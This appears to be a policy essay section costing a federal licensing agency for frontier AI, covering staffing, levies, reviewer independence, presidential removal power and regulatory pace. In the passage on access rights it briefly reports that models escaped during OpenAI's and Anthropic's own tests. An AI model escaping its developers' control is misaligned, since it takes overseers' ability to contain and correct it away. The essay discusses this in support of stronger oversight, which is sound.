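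Computing is about 7% of staff costs in the low case, close to the 8% that IFP budgeted for CAISI. It is 25% in the high case, where the agency runs some models on its own chips. The security figures are the least certain. The low figure assumes that most testing happens on the developers' computers, and the high figure assumes that the agency sometimes holds a model's weights and must protect them from foreign spies.

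The low case would cost more than three times CAISI's 2026 budget, and the high case about half the NRC's. The high case has a staff of 600, which fits Stein and colleagues' figure of "hundreds" of employees better than the low case's staff does.

Even these estimates hold only if applications are spread out over the year. A reviewer has about 125 productive hours in a month, so finishing a 10,000-hour review in 30 days takes 80 people, the low case's entire reviewing staff. The agency could handle twelve models a year only if they came one at a time. If two developers applied in the same month, the agency would have to delay one review or give each half the hours it needs.

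### Three ways to raise the money

Suppose the payers are the six imaginary developers from the New York example. A earns $25 billion a year from AI, B $10 billion, C $50 billion, D $30 billion, and E and F $5 billion each. C submits a third of the models. The first plan recovers the whole budget through hourly fees. The second uses a levy proportional to AI revenue, with no company paying more than 25%. In the third, taxes cover 40% of the budget and the same levy formula raises the rest. The table gives the low case first, then the high case.

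| | Hourly fees | Formula levy | Levy plus taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid by developers | $50m / $500m | $50m / $500m | $30m / $300m |
| Largest developer's share of agency income | 33% | 25% | 15% |
| Income lost if C pays nothing for a year | $16.7m / $167m | $12.5m / $125m | $7.5m / $75m |
| Extra yearly cost if applications double | $31m / $330m | $31m / $330m | $31m / $330m |
| When the extra money arrives | As new reviewers work billable hours | When the agency raises the levy | When the levy rises or Congress adds money |

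If C left under hourly fees, the low-case agency could eventually cut the 27 or so reviewers who had worked on C's models. It would still have to spread its fixed costs over fewer hours, so the rate would rise from $417 to about $500. If it kept those reviewers in case C came back, the rate would rise further.

Under the formula levy, the agency could bill the remaining five companies for the missing $12.5 million. But A and D would already be paying the 25% maximum, so B, E and F would have to cover the whole amount, and their bills would double. The statute could avoid this by relaxing the cap when a company leaves, or by letting the agency draw on a reserve for the first year.

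A surge in applications causes trouble under every funding plan. Even with hourly fees, the agency can bill only for the hours its reviewers work. If applications double and it has no new reviewers, its income stays the same while the queue grows. It needs money from another source to hire and train reviewers before it can bill for their time.

The mixed plan is the least vulnerable to losing a developer, but it makes Congress the largest payer, at 40%, so the agency would be more exposed to a missed appropriation. Taxes are still the natural way to pay for preparation, because hourly fees would bring in nothing before the first application. If the agency hired its whole staff a year before that application, salaries and overhead alone would cost $42 million in the low case and $360 million in the high one. A levy could also cover this if the law let the agency collect it before issuing any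 licenses.

The developers could afford any of these plans. If each of the six spent only the $1 billion a year on AI research and development in Anthropic's threshold, the agency would cost 0.8% of their combined spending in the low case and 8.3% in the high case. The leading companies are far larger than that threshold suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic announced in April that its run-rate revenue, its current sales projected over a full year, had passed $30 billion. A quarter of the agency's budget would be 0.04% of that revenue in the low case and 0.4% in the high case.

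A new company might find the fees much harder to pay. Under hourly fees, one review would cost about $4.2 million in the low case and $20.8 million in the high case. The high figure is about 4% of revenue for a company that earned $500 million. Axios reports that critics already fear AI rules will entrench the largest developers, which have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification. High review fees would add to that advantage. A levy based on revenue would charge small companies less, though they would still have to pay their own staff to prepare an application.

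### What each safeguard costs and where it can fail

A levy fixed by formula is the cheapest protection, costing the agency almost nothing beyond some accountants and lawyers, and it prevents developers from bargaining over their own bills. But the formula only divides the total among developers. If the statute also fixes the total, or lets it rise only with inflation, the agency will fall behind as its work grows. This happened to the minimum tax funding for the FDA's drug reviews. Tying the total to the number and difficulty of the previous year's reviews would help, with any further increase requiring a vote in Congress.

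The law also has to define who owes the levy. Ball and Ramakrishnan show that this is hard to do based on the computing power used to train a model. Officials would have to decide whether to count the computing used to generate artificial training data, failed runs that the developer restarted, or learning that continues after release. Companies could also arrange their work to stay just under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to identify companies by something like their total yearly spending on AI research, which is harder to disguise and doesn't change with each new training method.

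A reserve would let the agency start hiring before the next budget. The reserve would need to hold $31 million in the low case, or $330 million in the high case, to pay for a full year of doubled applications. Collecting that over five years would add about 13% to the agency's yearly cost. Developers would be tempted to ask for the money back in years with few applications, as nuclear licensees have done with the NRC's unspent funds. A reserve also can't supply trained reviewers at short notice. The agency could use part of it to keep a small surplus of staff, who would build new tests when there were few applications, and to keep contracts open with the national laboratories.

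Special pay scales are affordable but politically awkward. Raising everyone's salary by $100,000 would add $12 million to the low case, almost a quarter of its budget. Paying all 120 staff $1 million, roughly what top AI companies can offer, would nearly triple the budget to about $147 million. Developers could easily cover that cost, but few legislators would vote to pay a government tester more than twice the president's salary. A more realistic law would allow very high pay for a few dozen specialists and rely on the work to attract others. It would also have to ensure that the agency uses its pay authority, since the NRC had used only one of its three new hiring and pay powers two years after Congress granted them.

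Limits on later employment reduce the temptation to please a future employer. Anthropic suggests a cooling-off period for outside evaluators, and the same rule could apply to agency staff. If 12 of the 120 employees in the low case left each year, and the agency paid each of them $195,000 to stay out of the industry for a year, the cost would be about $2.3 million a year. An unpaid ban would be cheaper but would deter good applicants, especially those who planned to serve for only two years.

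A narrower rule might bar reviewers only from companies whose models they had reviewed. That works well at an agency with hundreds of licensees. In the low case, a 30-day review would take up the whole reviewing staff, so every reviewer would soon have reviewed models from all six developers, and the narrow rule would have the same effect as a complete ban.

Rotating reviewers between developers has the same problem. It is meant to stop them from growing too close to one company, but it only works if the agency has enough reviewers to form separate teams. Handovers also take time. If they added 5% to the hours, the low-case agency would need four more reviewers, which would cost $1.4 million a year. The agency should change teams between reviews, not during them, because a new reviewer has to learn how the developer built and tested the model. Some knowledge will inevitably be lost, and the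 developer will notice when the new team doesn't know what the old one asked.

Outside experts can catch errors that a close-knit staff would miss. If a second team repeated a fifth of every review, at the same cost per person as the agency's own staff, it would cost $5.6 million in the low case and $48 million in the high case. The hard part would be finding independent experts, because most people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer, hope to, or depend on one for access. ControlAI would recruit an advisory group from leading universities, but academics may have industry grants too, and part-time advisers see mainly what the staff choose to show them. Anthropic proposes that agencies rate outside evaluators on the rigor of their public reasoning and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Random assignment would work better than letting each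 developer choose its evaluator, as it did for pollution auditors in Gujarat, but there may be too few qualified teams for it to make much difference.

Without guaranteed access to models, the other safeguards achieve little. The agency needs a legal right to test unreleased models, including versions without their usual refusals, to read internal test results, and to interview staff. Most of the cost of this access is budgeted under security. A developer could still undermine the right by supplying a slow connection or answering questions late while a deadline runs. The law should therefore start the review period only when the agency confirms that it has everything it asked for, and pause it whenever access breaks down. The law also has to cover models that a company uses only internally. Otherwise the agency would have had no right to examine the models that escaped during OpenAI's and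 Anthropic's own tests.

### The president's power to remove regulators

None of these safeguards protects the agency's leaders from the president. Congress has traditionally tried to protect commissioners by giving them fixed terms and allowing the president to remove them only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this limit on removal for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

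*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) put that precedent in question. In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without alleging misconduct. Lower courts ordered her reinstatement, but that September the Supreme Court let the removal take effect while it considered the case. It agreed to decide whether Congress may restrict the president's power to fire such commissioners and whether a court can return a fired official to office. The administration argued that the Constitution gives the president control over everyone who exercises executive power. Under that argument, a president could fire the head of an AI agency for granting or refusing a license.

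An AI agency therefore shouldn't depend on its leaders' job security. ControlAI would give the agency's commissioners staggered terms and allow neither party more than a bare majority, but these protections are only as strong as the limits on removing commissioners. Even a commissioner with a good legal case could be out of office for many months while the courts decided it, and the model she had refused to approve might be on sale by then.

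A developer-funded agency would be as vulnerable to presidential pressure as a publicly funded one, because a president who could replace its head could also ask that person to slow hiring or drop a case. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that President Trump insists he alone should have the authority to regulate AI, while Senator Thune thinks Congress "has a job to do".

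Some protections don't depend on who runs the agency. Congress can require it to publish its standard, the staff's recommendation and written reasons for every decision, with secret details removed. A president could still overrule the staff, but the public would know. Anthropic proposes that the agency treat models of equal capability alike and that developers be able to appeal quickly to a court. It also suggests requiring the agency to sue before imposing a penalty, so that a judge whom the president can't fire would make the final decision.

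Courts protect developers better than they protect the public, though. A company the agency unfairly blocks will appeal, but nobody may be entitled to appeal when the agency approves a dangerous model under political pressure. Congress could let states or public-interest groups bring such cases. It could also leave state regulators in place as a second check, since the president can't fire them. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan. Anthropic argues that Congress should override them only if it enacts a federal system at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures, and only for the specific functions that system takes over.

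### Whether any agency could keep up

A common objection is that AI changes too fast for any regulator to keep up. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a California bill, vetoed by the governor in September 2024, that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its drafters expected the next important models to need much more training than the last. But OpenAI's o1, released around the same time, got much of its improvement from reasoning for longer before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, was better at programming than many leading models, and the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

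The shortage of expertise makes this worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the government lacks technical knowledge and regulatory capacity in this area. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that Congress isn't expert on AI because "we are not in the frontier labs with them", according to Kight and colleagues. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, adds that regulators can usually buy a product, take it apart and test it against public science. They can't do that with frontier AI, because the most advanced models stay inside the companies and even their makers don't fully understand how they work.

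If applications doubled every year and each review took as long as before, the low-case agency would need to grow from 80 reviewers to 640 in three years. No plausible pay scale would attract that many qualified people so quickly.

Because the technology keeps changing, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. An agency that already supervised OpenAI would not have needed a new threshold to ask about o1. It could examine how the company tests its models, protects its secrets and guards against sabotage. Much of that stays the same from one model to the next, so reviewers could spend their time on what had changed. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't take a position on licensing, and their approach would work equally well under a weaker law. It carries the risk the FAA ran into with the 737 MAX, when a familiar part of the design changed and nobody reconsidered the earlier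 decisions.

Hadfield suggests building expertise before deciding what else to regulate. In a plan she first proposed with two colleagues in 2023, developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose how they trained them, what tests they ran and what risks they know about. They wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. The experts who ran the registry would see every major developer's work and could become the "seed crystal" of a later agency. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could stop its sale quickly by suspending the registration. A registry would cost much less than either case in the budget, but would also catch fewer mistakes, since its staff would read disclosures instead of repeating the tests.

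Hadfield also proposes a regulatory market, which would encourage private companies to invent and supply better ways of regulating AI. This could spread the work among more people and bring in private investment, but the government would still need experts who can recognize a bad private regulator.

The objection also overlooks that licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer. An ordinary regulator has to find a danger and prove it while the product is on sale. Under licensing, the developer can't release the model until it has shown that the model meets the standard, so a smaller staff can ask for better evidence and wait. The staff need to know enough to recognize weak evidence, but they don't have to understand the model as well as its developers do. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a few hundred public employees can find vulnerabilities that leading developers missed.

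That advantage disappears if the law automatically approves a model when the review deadline passes. It also has a downside, because a slow agency would keep useful models from the public and might push developers to release them abroad first. AI tools could shorten reviews by running tests and reading long records, and the agency could use the same models as the developers. It would need other ways to check the models' work, since a model may miss the same faults in its successor that its developer missed.

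A review before release can also come too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that if dangerous properties emerge, they will probably do so during training, when they are hardest to measure. ControlAI would require a license before training begins, which addresses the timing, but reviewers would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. They could examine the company's security, its plans for testing during training, and the test results that would make it stop. The agency would then need staff who could follow a training run for months, and neither budget case includes them.
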